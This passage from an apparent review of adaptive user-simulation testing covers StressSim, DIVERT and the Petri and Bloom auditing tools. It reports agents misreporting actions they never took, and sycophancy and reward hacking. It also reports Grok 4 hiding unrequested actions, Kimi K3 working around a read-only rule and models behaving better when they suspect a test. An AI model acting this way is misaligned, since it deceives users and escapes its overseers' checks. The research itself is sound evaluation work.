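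The final score for each task uses five valid conversations, probably all new, though the paper doesn't say so outright. At least four must be new, because the search runs only one conversation per candidate. Reusing that one would bias the score toward failure, because the search favours failures. If every task's five included a failure from the search, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate over the other four would be 0.415, not the reported 0.332. Its success rate with the standard user is 0.480.

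### Trying the instructions on another target

The transfer experiment used the same retail tasks with a different target model. Each task reused the planner instructions that the search had found for it when testing another model. "First-attempt alignment" is the share of cases in which the simulated user conveyed everything required on the first attempt.

| Target | Instructions found against | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | First-attempt alignment |
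|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none (standard user) | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.320 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.456 | 0.668 | 0.184 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | itself | 0.384 | 0.668 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none (standard user) | 0.480 | 0.704 | 0.296 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.488 | 0.736 | 0.264 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.524 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.92 |
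| GPT-5.6 Sol | itself | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.112 | 1.00 |

Instructions found against the two smaller models left GPT-5.6 Sol close to its baseline, while a search against Sol itself cut its pass^4 by 62%, to 0.112. A tester who used only the borrowed instructions would have overestimated how well Sol handles difficult users. The transfer results also serve as a control for the simulator's design. The same three modules barely changed Sol's results when they followed adversarial instructions found against other models, so the larger drop probably comes from fitting the instructions to Sol.

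Sharma and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The published rates are consistent with 50 tasks and five conversations per task. If so, the standard error of the difference between two pass^4 scores could be as large as 0.09. Sol's score fell by a little over two standard errors of that size under its own search. The partial transfer from GPT-5.4 nano to Gemini, whose score fell by 0.136, is less certain, and a modest transfer to Sol could have gone undetected.

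### What the difficult users do

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract tactics from the winning instructions, grouped tactics with similar meanings using a numerical measure, and then used GPT-5.5 to label every set of instructions with the tactics it contained. One set can contain several tactics.

| Tactic | Example of what the user does | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure | Holds back a constraint or later goal until a certain point | 48% | 34% |
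| Reliance on memory | Refers to an earlier detail without repeating it | 50% | 0% |
| Relative choices | Asks for a ranked or non-default option | 36% | 0% |
| Evidence and identifiers | Tests whether the target confuses an available option with a completed booking | 24% | 8% |
| Several items or actions | Makes the target keep track of different items or orders | 0% | 18% |
| Changes at confirmation | Changes or withholds a decision just before the target acts | 6% | 14% |
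| Order of actions | Asks for things in an order where an early action can block a later one | 0% | 8% |
| Noisy language | Sends fragments or messages with surface errors | 10% | 0% |

Staged disclosure is the only tactic common in both benchmarks. TIPER's personas often did something similar, mentioning requests one at a time, so staged disclosure is a good candidate for a general weakness. The order-of-actions tactic fits the shop's rule that the agent can exchange items only once per order.

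The τ-bench percentages add up to 82%, so at least 18% of the winning instructions there contain none of the eight tactics. The classifier may have missed some tactics. The search may also have sometimes chosen a fairly ordinary user because the target happened to fail in that user's only conversation.

### Checking the validity judge

Two annotators applied the judge's rubric to 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had marked invalid. The judge's agreement with the annotators on final validity, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for one and 0.84 for the other. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.84.

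Agreement was much weaker on whether the user had given all the required information, at 0.34 with one annotator and 0.74 with the other. The judge's reported precision implies that it flagged 13 conversations as incomplete, of which one annotator confirmed 3 and the other 8. It missed none that either annotator flagged. Sharma and colleagues consider over-flagging the safer error, since it discards acceptable conversations instead of admitting bad ones. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.53, so the criterion needs a clearer definition.

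The judge also accepted some invalid conversations. The figures for final validity imply that it accepted 51, of which one annotator considered 5 invalid and the other 3. That is an error rate of 6% to 10% in a general sample. The rate could be higher among the winning users, because a search over many candidates can also select for the judge's mistakes.

One published retail failure may be such a mistake. Mei Davis, a recurring τ-bench customer, first wants to return a broken office chair, then asks to exchange it "for the same item". The agent replies that an exchange requires a different version and later offers a list, using one item's number as an example. She picks that item, a black chair with adjustable armrests. The agent says it made this exchange, but the recorded action exchanges the original chair for an identical one.

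Sharma and colleagues count this as an agent error, and the agent did misreport its action. But the simulated user's words suggest that she actually wanted an identical chair. If so, she abandoned her goal, and the recorded action was closer to it than the exchange she confirmed.

In a much clearer case, a customer asks Kimi to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. Kimi confirms the right items and says it has submitted the return, but it never calls the tool that creates one. The customer then asks about the return label in four consecutive messages, which seems repetitive, but Kimi had already made the false claim.

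### Low reasoning effort and exact checks

Sharma and colleagues say they used low reasoning effort in the main experiments because of cost, which may help explain the weak baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 48% of retail conversations with the standard user, whereas Xie and colleagues measured 78% for the older GPT-5.4 on a later version of the retail tasks. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 89% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on *τ²-Bench*. The versions and set-ups differ, but a model that reasons for longer might avoid many of the mistakes that StressSim found.

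High baselines don't guarantee robustness, though. In *XYEval*, the simulated user suggests a plausible but wrong solution, such as upgrading to business class, and is told to back down if the agent objects. GPT-5.5's average fell from 89% to 69%.

Sharma and colleagues also used only tasks where a program can check success. If a language model judged success, the search might find users who fool that judge rather than confuse the target. The faulty answer keys in τ-bench are also a risk. A task with an impossible key fails with every user, so it lowers the baseline but can't produce a drop. Ambiguous tasks are riskier, because the search can find a user who leads the target to a reasonable interpretation that the key rejects.

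### One user per task or one for all tasks

A separate search for each task will always look at least as damaging as a search for one persona, if both can choose from the same users and measure them perfectly. With $J_i(p)$ as the target's average score on task $i$ with user $p$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_p J_i(p) \ \le\ \min_p \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(p).$$

StressSim approximates the left side and TIPER approximates the right side. Suppose a model scores 0 on an exchange and 1 on an address change with persona A, and 1 and 0.5 with persona B. The hardest single persona is A, with an average score of 0.5. Choosing A for the exchange and B for the address change lowers the average to 0.25, although neither persona alone produces an average that low.

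StressSim's average is therefore an average over worst cases. It can show that many retail tasks have a user with the same goal who makes the target unreliable, but not how often customers behave that way or whether one habit causes trouble across retail tasks. TIPER's test on unseen tasks can show whether a habit causes trouble across tasks, but it can miss a weakness that matters in only one. Retail may have many of these task-specific weaknesses, since Xie and colleagues found that the four hand-written users hardly lowered scores there and often raised them.

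Testing the instructions in new conversations on the same task corrects for lucky runs during the search, but it doesn't show whether they work on other tasks. Many probably wouldn't without rewriting. The model that writes them isn't allowed to include hidden task facts, but the published examples still refer to a broken chair and a package sent to the wrong place. Sharma and colleagues could test the more general tactics by giving instructions found on one task to simulated users with other tasks. Developers can already use the task-specific versions as repeatable test cases, provided someone reads the conversations before blaming the agent.

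## DIVERT: branching from the middle of a conversation

StressSim holds up to 20 conversations per task and starts each one from the greeting, so the customer explains what she wants and the agent looks up her booking every time before anything difficult happens. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) argue that this wastes computation on nearly identical openings. They also argue that ordinary simulated users tend to be cooperative, so reruns mostly repeat the likeliest replies. If a user gives a particular awkward reply in one conversation out of 50, ten reruns have only an 18% chance of including it.

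DIVERT (diversity-induced evaluation via branching of trajectories), a system from IBM Research, saves the state of each conversation along the way and starts new ones from the middle. Researchers had used saved states this way before. The Go-Explore algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020) plays computer games by returning to a promising saved state and exploring from there. *Nyx-Net* (2021), a tool for testing network software, saves the program's state after an opening that many tests share.

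### How a branch is made

For each task, DIVERT works as follows:

1. The target has a few full conversations with an ordinary simulated user. Before every user turn, the program saves the messages, the database, the random seed and the internal state of both the target and the simulated user.
2. The program takes the saved conversations in rotation and picks the next one.
3. A language model reads the whole conversation and chooses the *junction*, the user turn where a different message would change the target's behaviour most without changing what the user wants.
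4. A language model writes three alternatives for that turn. Its prompt asks for a message that fits the user's intent but challenges the agent in a new way.
5. The program keeps the alternative least similar to the original message.
6. It restores the state from just before the junction, inserts the new message and lets the conversation run to its end. The result joins the saved conversations, so later branches can start from it.

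For step 5, a small model converts each message $u$ into a list of numbers $\phi(u)$ that represents its meaning. The program then picks

$$u^* = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \frac{\phi(u_k) \cdot \phi(u)}{\lVert\phi(u_k)\rVert \, \lVert\phi(u)\rVert},$$

where $u$ is the original message and $u_1$ to $u_3$ are the alternatives. The fraction is 1 when two messages point in the same direction and falls as their meanings diverge. The chosen alternatives had an average similarity of 0.71 to the original, compared with 0.82 for the closest of the three. They also led to conversations that differed more from the original afterwards.

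One airline task tests whether the agent refuses a customer who lies about having insurance. Anya Garcia is sick and wants a refund for her flight. In the original conversation, she says she doesn't have her policy number with her, only a receipt for $300 of travel insurance. The agent checks the reservation, finds no insurance and transfers her to a human, which passes the test. DIVERT branches at the message about the receipt. This time she gives an insurance confirmation number, and the agent believes her and cancels the booking.

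The agent is at fault because the record still shows no insurance, but the language model made up the confirmation number. That is acceptable in a task about a lying customer. In most tasks, though, an invented fact could make success impossible. TIPER's check rejects personas that tell the user to invent facts, and DIVERT has no equivalent check.

### Looking for variety

Nakash and colleagues take conversations in rotation so as not to favour failed ones. DIVERT's planner therefore adapts to what the user and target said, but not to whether the target passed. TIPER and StressSim, by contrast, keep developing whatever has made the target fail. Because DIVERT spends as much effort on successes as on failures, it can find a failure in a task the target had always passed, as in the Anya Garcia case. But it doesn't follow up on that failure to test how many other false claims the target would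 accept.

The variety is also fairly local, because DIVERT compares an alternative with the message it replaces but not with earlier branches. Two branches from the same turn could therefore be near copies. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes STELLAR-D, which tests single requests instead of conversations. It keeps an archive of failing tests and rewards new tests for being different from those in the archive. Across five systems, it found fewer failures than the same kind of search without this reward, but it covered more types of failure on all five. A high failure count is therefore poor evidence that a search has found many different problems.

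### What the branches add

In the main experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played both the target and the user. The table shows results for the 50 airline tasks. Its token counts include only the tokens the target generated.

| Full conversations per task | Branches per task | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 15.0 | 37 | 388,000 |
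| 2 | 2 | 18.4 | 40 | 658,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.2 | 43 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 8 | 19.7 | 44 | 1.4 million |
| 8 | 0 | 14.7 | 41 | 1.5 million |

Adding eight branches raised the number of tasks with a failure from 37 to 44 but used another million tokens. Plain reruns using about the same number of tokens gave 41, so the gain from branching was three tasks. The advantage was larger in retail, where five reruns found failures in 78 of 114 tasks, and two reruns with four branches found them in 90, both using 1.8 million tokens. In telecom, at 1.9 million tokens, reruns found failures in 90 of 114 tasks and branching found them in 95.

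On the airline tasks, branching produced more failures per token because a branch used fewer tokens than a full conversation, about 2,500 compared with 3,900. The published rates imply that the two initial conversations failed about 58% of the time and the eight branches about 54%, so the branched users weren't harder. In telecom, with four branches, the implied failure rate was higher for branches, at about 60% compared with 45% for full conversations.

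Some of those extra failures may be inherited from before the junction. If the target has already made an irreversible mistake by then, the branch fails whatever the user says, and the count rises without a new fault. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, show how hard it is to spot such a point by reading. They restarted coding agents from many steps of 47 failed runs, 331 times per run on average, to measure the remaining chance of success. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each transcript. Of 162 marks, 43 came after the chance of success had fallen below 15% for good, and only 7 were at the step where it dropped most. DIVERT's junction chooser picks a user message instead of a mistake, but it also has to find a turning point from a transcript. Inherited failures have less effect on the number of tasks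 with a failure, because repeated failures on one task count only once.

Nakash and colleagues also argue that plain reruns eventually stop finding new failures. The airline results support this: one conversation per task exposed failures in 32 tasks, four conversations exposed failures in 40, and ten exposed failures in 42. But the number of retail tasks with failures rose from 78 to 90 between five and ten reruns, so reruns were still finding many new failures.

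An ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time to help show where the benefit comes from. Each version used 12 conversations per task, and the figures are averages over the three domains.

| Version | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 resumed at a junction with the ordinary user | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a new message written to challenge the target | 15.8 | 80 |
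| The same, keeping the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Resuming from a junction saves tokens but by itself finds failures in fewer tasks than starting over. With the new message, it finds failures in more tasks than starting over. Choosing the least similar alternative finds failures in just one more task, which could easily be chance, since all the experiments used a single random seed.

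The savings are also less certain in money than in tokens. DIVERT needs about 430 extra tokens per branch to choose the junction and write the alternatives, but that figure can't include the text the models read, because the instructions alone are longer than 430 tokens. A resumed target also has to process the earlier conversation again unless the system running it can reuse stored work. Such reuse is possible because branches share 35% to 58% of their tokens exactly with the original, whereas separate runs share about 0.5%. Nakash and colleagues did not measure how much it saves.

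Branching also helped with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. At about 870,000 tokens, it found failures in 38 airline tasks, compared with 33 for plain reruns. Another experiment kept GPT-OSS-120B as the target and had Gemini play the user. Branching raised failures per token there too, but the task counts match those of the opposite pairing in all nine published settings, which looks like a copying error.

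Both main targets are weak by current standards. Wu and colleagues report airline scores of 84% to 90% for five newer models, which leaves far fewer failures to find. A wrong suggestion from the user cut those scores to between 42% and 64%, so what the user says still matters greatly. Branching might be more useful for these models, because plain reruns would mostly succeed, but that needs testing.

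### Did the user still want the same thing?

Nakash and colleagues checked whether the branched messages kept to the task. They gave GPT-OSS-120B the purpose of an airline task and one user message, and used it to classify whether the message pursued that purpose. It classified 28.12% of the original messages and 25.27% of the branched ones as not doing so. The difference is 21 messages out of more than 700, which is too small to show that branching keeps messages closer to the task, but there is no sign that it makes them stray more.

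Both rates are also high, which is the bigger concern. The check ran after the experiment and removed nothing, so when a user drifted from the task and the target then failed, the failure still counted. Some flagged messages were probably harmless, because the judge saw each message without the rest of the conversation. A correct answer to a question about a booking number, for example, may not look like an attempt to get a refund. But the judge may also have missed some problems, because it had instructions to ignore completeness and couldn't detect contradictions with earlier messages.

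Barres and colleagues read whole airline conversations and found a user error that prevented success in 13% of them, which is a better guide to the damage. Even that rate matters when one failure is enough to count a task. If errors were independent, a task with two conversations would have a 24% chance of containing at least one such error, and a task with ten would have a 75% chance. More conversations therefore produce more tasks with a "failure", even if the target never gets anything wrong, so it is fairer to compare methods with equal numbers of conversations. Ten reruns found failures in 42 airline tasks, and two reruns with eight branches found them in 44.

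### Drivers who change tactics

Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, tested a prototype assistant from a car maker and gave each method a fixed amount of time instead of a token budget. DeepSeek-V3 played a driver with a request such as a route with a charging stop and dinner before eight. At each turn, the system could choose one of five tactics:

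- change the subject and come back to it later
- make an ambiguous request
- add constraints a few at a time
- ask for something dangerous or distracting
- demand a plan with at least three stops and tight timing

Each tactic is meant to elicit one kind of failure. After each reply, GPT-5 mini labels any failures, and once a tactic's intended failure has appeared, the system drops that tactic for the rest of the conversation. Like DIVERT, the system is meant to move on to something new, but the target's failures determine when it does. The comparison runs used the same driver and judge models and the same opening requests, without the tactics or the feedback.

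The researchers ran the assistant on six different language models, with six four-hour runs per model for each method.

| Measure | Guided driver | Unguided driver |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,895 | 5,655 |
| Share that failed | 82.7% | 19.2% |
| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Conversations with at least three types of failure | 81.1% | 20.5% |
| Failed conversations left after removing near-duplicates | 2,394 | 1,084 |

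The guided driver's failure rate was more than four times the unguided driver's, but each of its conversations took about twice as long. Over 144 hours of testing per method, there were about 17 failures an hour with guidance and 7.5 without, which is still a useful gain for a developer with a fixed amount of testing time.

The tactics may not be the only reason guided drivers did better. Guided drivers were polite or impatient and had up to 8 or 10 turns, while unguided drivers were neutral and had at most 8. Some of the recorded failures are also doubtful. When the driver asked for something dangerous, the most common result was a "fallback response", which the rubric defines as an unjustified refusal. Refusing a dangerous request is usually correct, so the judge may have counted some good answers as failures. Twelve people scored 37 guided conversations and agreed with the judge about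 as well as with one another, but nobody scored the unguided ones.

Negi and colleagues report 2.96 times as many distinct failure types per conversation with guidance as without it. But the judge chose from only eight types, and five of these had tactics designed to produce them. Poor planning appeared in 62.3% of guided conversations and 0.6% of unguided ones. A large gap is expected here because only the guided driver was told to demand difficult plans.

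It is also unclear how many different faults caused the 2,394 failed conversations. The duplicate filter compared their wording and removed none of the guided ones, so this "unique" count is just the number of failures. Software testers have long had the same problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a study of tools that search for inputs that crash a program, found that one bug can account for many crashing inputs and that common automatic methods are poor at grouping these inputs by cause.

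A second measure sorted the failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. Unguided drivers reached slightly more of them, 99.0% against 96.9% for the guided driver. But the sorting produced only about two to four clusters per model, with so much overlap that almost any large sample would reach nearly all of them. The guided driver may have found many new faults, or the same few faults hundreds of times. Developers could find out by fixing one fault at a time and checking how many of the failed scenarios then pass.

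## Petri and Bloom: automated auditors that look for misaligned behaviour

A program found most of the failures described so far by comparing a database with an answer key, but a database doesn't record whether a chatbot flattered or misled its user. Petri and Bloom are open-source tools that use simulated users to look for what their developers call misaligned behaviour. This includes sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), deception, help with harmful requests, and drastic actions that nobody asked for. Petri explores many behaviours at once, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

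### One sycophancy audit

A Petri audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short text describing a situation and the behaviour to look for. A language model called the *auditor* then acts as the planner, the simulated user and the environment. Anthropic, which makes Claude and first developed Petri, gives the auditor six actions: it can set the target's standing instructions, send messages, invent tools, write the tools' results, roll the conversation back, and end it. For example, when the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the file's contents.

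Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for sycophancy in coding agents, which they defined as supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. An audit of this kind might go as follows:

1. The seed tells the auditor to play a developer who wants approval for a flawed change and pushes back if the agent objects.
2. The auditor sets up a coding assistant with tools for reading files and running tests. As the developer, it asks the target to approve a change that speeds up a shop's checkout by removing the check for duplicate payments.
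3. The target asks for the file, and the auditor writes some plausible code. The target warns that customers could pay twice.
4. The developer says he has run payment systems for years and the check is pointless. The target stands by its warning.
5. The auditor rolls back to just before that reply and tries a friendlier developer, who is tired and has worked on the change all week. This time the target agrees that the change is fine.
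6. The auditor ends the conversation. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, along with other qualities such as deception.

The judge has to distinguish between a target that gives in to pressure and one that responds to new evidence. If the developer had pointed to a second payment check elsewhere in the code, the target would have been right to change its answer.

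The rollback resembles DIVERT's branching, but the auditor decides when to go back and what to try next. The adaptation therefore happens within one audit. Between audits, a person reads the transcripts and revises the seeds, whereas TIPER and StressSim use a language model for this.

Slater and colleagues paired each of two auditors with each of two targets and ran 20 sycophancy audits per pairing. The table gives the average scores from three judges, where a higher score means more sycophancy.

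| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

DeepSeek's model was the more sycophantic target with both auditors, but the gap between the targets was 2.35 points with one auditor and 5.05 with the other. Using a single auditor would have ranked the targets correctly but given a poor estimate of how much they differed.

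### Exploring widely or counting one behaviour

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025. The first experiments ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once on each target model, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of that time.

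The finding about Grok 4 better illustrates what broad exploration can do. The model would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when the user asked about it. A tester who wrote separate tests for unrequested actions and deception could easily have missed the combination.

Petri's scores don't measure how often a model misbehaves, though. Anthropic warns that they mean little except in comparison with other models' scores, because they depend on how many seeds give a behaviour a chance to appear. If only 10 of the 181 seeds left room for sycophancy, a model that was sycophantic in all 10 would still have a low average.

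Bloom, also from 2025, is meant to measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom analyses the description, writes scenarios in which the behaviour could appear, runs them, and has a judge score the transcripts. The share of transcripts that show the behaviour can serve as the measurement. Because every scenario is written with that behaviour in mind, the share depends on the scenarios and doesn't estimate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

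Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a similarly structured pipeline to check models they had trained to have bad habits. They trained 14 habits into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in all, and also trained the models not to admit to their habits. For each model, the pipeline generated 50 scenarios aimed at its habit. A classifier scored the responses from 0 to 10, and the result was the share of responses that scored at least 5.

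The right answer is known for these models, which it usually isn't in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chat with each model and make ten guesses about its habit. In some runs the investigator could also read 50 transcripts from Petri's first version. The investigator found the habit in 30.9% of the runs with Petri transcripts and 35.5% of those without. But Petri raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a habit of deferring to users, which is close to sycophancy. For a habit concerning animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37.

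Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to the default seeds, which mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage. Petri seems unlikely to find much that its seeds leave out, just as Agent-Testing Agent is limited by its list of weaknesses.

Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also uses it to run simulated deployments in which an agent's mistakes would plausibly do harm. The tool is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists more than 170 built-in seeds. Testers can customise the auditor and the target separately in the latest major version, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

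### What the auditor reads changes what it finds

An auditor that invents a whole company, its files and its staff will sometimes make them unconvincing. The target may then suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic tried two ways of reducing evaluation awareness in Petri 2.0. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names and background and moving opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would lower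 a rate of 20% to about 10.5%.

Some targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after these changes. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had overlooked the opportunity to act, which was now surrounded by mundane material. A score can therefore fall without any improvement in the target, because the audit no longer tests the behaviour.

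Another remedy is to give the auditor real material to copy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. To measure the effect, they showed a model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the audit transcript, so it would be about 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart. In audits for reward hacking, where an agent games a task instead of solving it, the real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

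Slater and colleagues got a different result. They compared an auditor given no extra material with one given a real codebase and one given transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Each figure in the table is the average reward hacking score, on a scale of 1 to 10, over 20 audits (18 in one case).

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
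| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

So Grok 4.5 as a target could score anywhere from 1.32 to 9.07, depending on which auditor was used and what it had been given to read. The judges agreed with each other moderately well, so noisy scoring can't explain a range that wide.

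The codebase lowered the score in both pairs where the score was high enough to fall. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor to a less provocative scenario, or that targets take fewer shortcuts when the work looks real. The second explanation fits the realism ratings, which clearly rose only in those two pairs.

The difference from Kissane and colleagues' result may be due to measurement. Slater and colleagues reran the earlier team's seeds with that team's larger library of codebases. Reward hacking fell in three of the four pairs when they scored it on their own ten-point scale. The change was not significant when they used the original yes-or-no grader, which can easily miss a moderate shift.

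The transcripts matter more for adaptive testing in general, because they record where this target has failed before, which is a simple version of what a planner reads. Slater and colleagues found that the auditor did much better when it received the transcripts along with the abstract of the benchmark they came from, which explains how to test for reward hacking with impossible coding tasks. The abstract alone produced most of this improvement. With the earlier team's seeds, the transcripts had no effect.

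So the auditor mostly benefited from a good description of the test, which would have helped it with any target. An adaptive system needs a control like this before its designers can credit its success to what it learned about the target. In StressSim's control, instructions found against other models barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Slater and colleagues' result doesn't rule out learning from transcripts, because their auditors read the results of someone else's tests, whereas a planner normally reads the results of its own and can follow up on them.

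### More computation and real deployment software

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further ways of making audits look real. One, *critique refinement*, uses a second copy of the target to improve each of the auditor's actions:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
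2. The copy of the target reads the conversation and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft. The copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.
4. After two rounds of revision, the winner meets the winners of three parallel attempts in a knockout. The audit continues with the last one left.

The other method, *DISH*, runs the target inside real coding software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The target receives that product's own instructions and tool definitions, but the auditor still writes the tool results. The table gives realism win rates as percentages. The first two columns of figures come from 149 of Petri's seeds, and the last two from 12 coding seeds and 12 rewordings of them.

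| Target | Standard Petri | Critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both methods helped every target, although only two of the gains from DISH were statistically significant. Using both methods on the coding seeds worked best, with GPT-5.5 reaching 9%. These are large relative gains from a very low base, and the strongest targets could still identify the audit more than 90% of the time.

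Some rise in realism scores was also to be expected from critique refinement, because the same model chose the most realistic action and later judged the realism of the whole transcript. CoReflect had a similar problem with rubrics selected for their spread. For critique refinement, two other models provided a more independent check by scoring how openly the targets voiced suspicion. Those scores fell for all four targets, though less clearly for GPT-5.5, which had rarely voiced suspicion.

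Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks. Many seeds involve sabotage or an agent copying itself elsewhere, which most programmers never ask for. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore started some audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even then, neither method reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, because the simulated environment still revealed that the session was an audit.

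Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether the money would be better spent on more attempts. They gave the standard auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it roll back freely, at 59% to 81% of the measured cost of critique refinement. It explored a median of five to nine branches per audit, depending on the target. The branch with the worst behaviour was more concerning than the single refined conversation, as expected when picking the worst of several. But the branches were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. More branches are therefore better for collecting failures, while refinement is better for a tester who worries that the target is behaving well because it recognises a test.

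Refined audits also found different failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, much as the target did in step 5 of the sycophancy audit. GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell. In standard audits, the model had sometimes taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and had nobody to report it to. The refined audits usually gave it someone to contact, and it raised the matter with them instead.

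Some refined audits also drifted from their seeds. An audit that drifts into ordinary conversation is very realistic but no longer tests the target. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for keeping to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to GPT-5.5's critiques, only about 9% of which took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

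### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions in a public collection, so they didn't have to invent much of the material. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. The auditor then continued as the user for up to three exchanges, imitating the real user's tone. A judge read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

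They used this method to test whether agents go beyond what the user wants in three situations. In the first, the user only asks questions and never requests a change. In the second, the file the agent needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's login is stored nearby. They ran 900 audits in total across three targets.

In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. The first two rates are close partly because the audit transcript includes the real opening, and nearly all the variation in realism came from the choice of session. Still, a clumsy continuation would have lowered the audits' rate, which barely differed from that of the original sessions. No target said outright that it was in a test, and 5 of the 900 transcripts contained a hint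 of suspicion, compared with 1 in 100 of the original sessions.

The rates of overstepping varied far more between situations than between models:

| Situation | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Changes files when asked only questions | 6% to 31% |
| Gets around the read-only setting | 87% to 94% |
| Uses the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |

The high rate for read-only files may be innocent, since an agent could mistake the setting for a fault to repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against changing such files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. In one audit, it quoted the rule and then reasoned that it had to "work around it". The repeat is a much better test than the original because a misunderstanding can no longer explain the behaviour.

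The low rate for the colleague's login is harder to interpret. In some audits the target never ran a command that would have shown it the login, so it could not have misused it. Lim and Neo accepted this as a consequence of using an auditor that doesn't push the target toward the login. Counting only the audits in which the target saw the login would give a more useful rate.

Another flaw, which auditing from scratch doesn't have, is that a target might notice it hadn't written the earlier messages and behave differently as a result. Every session came from a Claude agent, and none of the three targets was a Claude model. Lim and Neo's scan for suspicion of testing wouldn't detect that a target had noticed this.

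### A low failure count from a target that suspects a test

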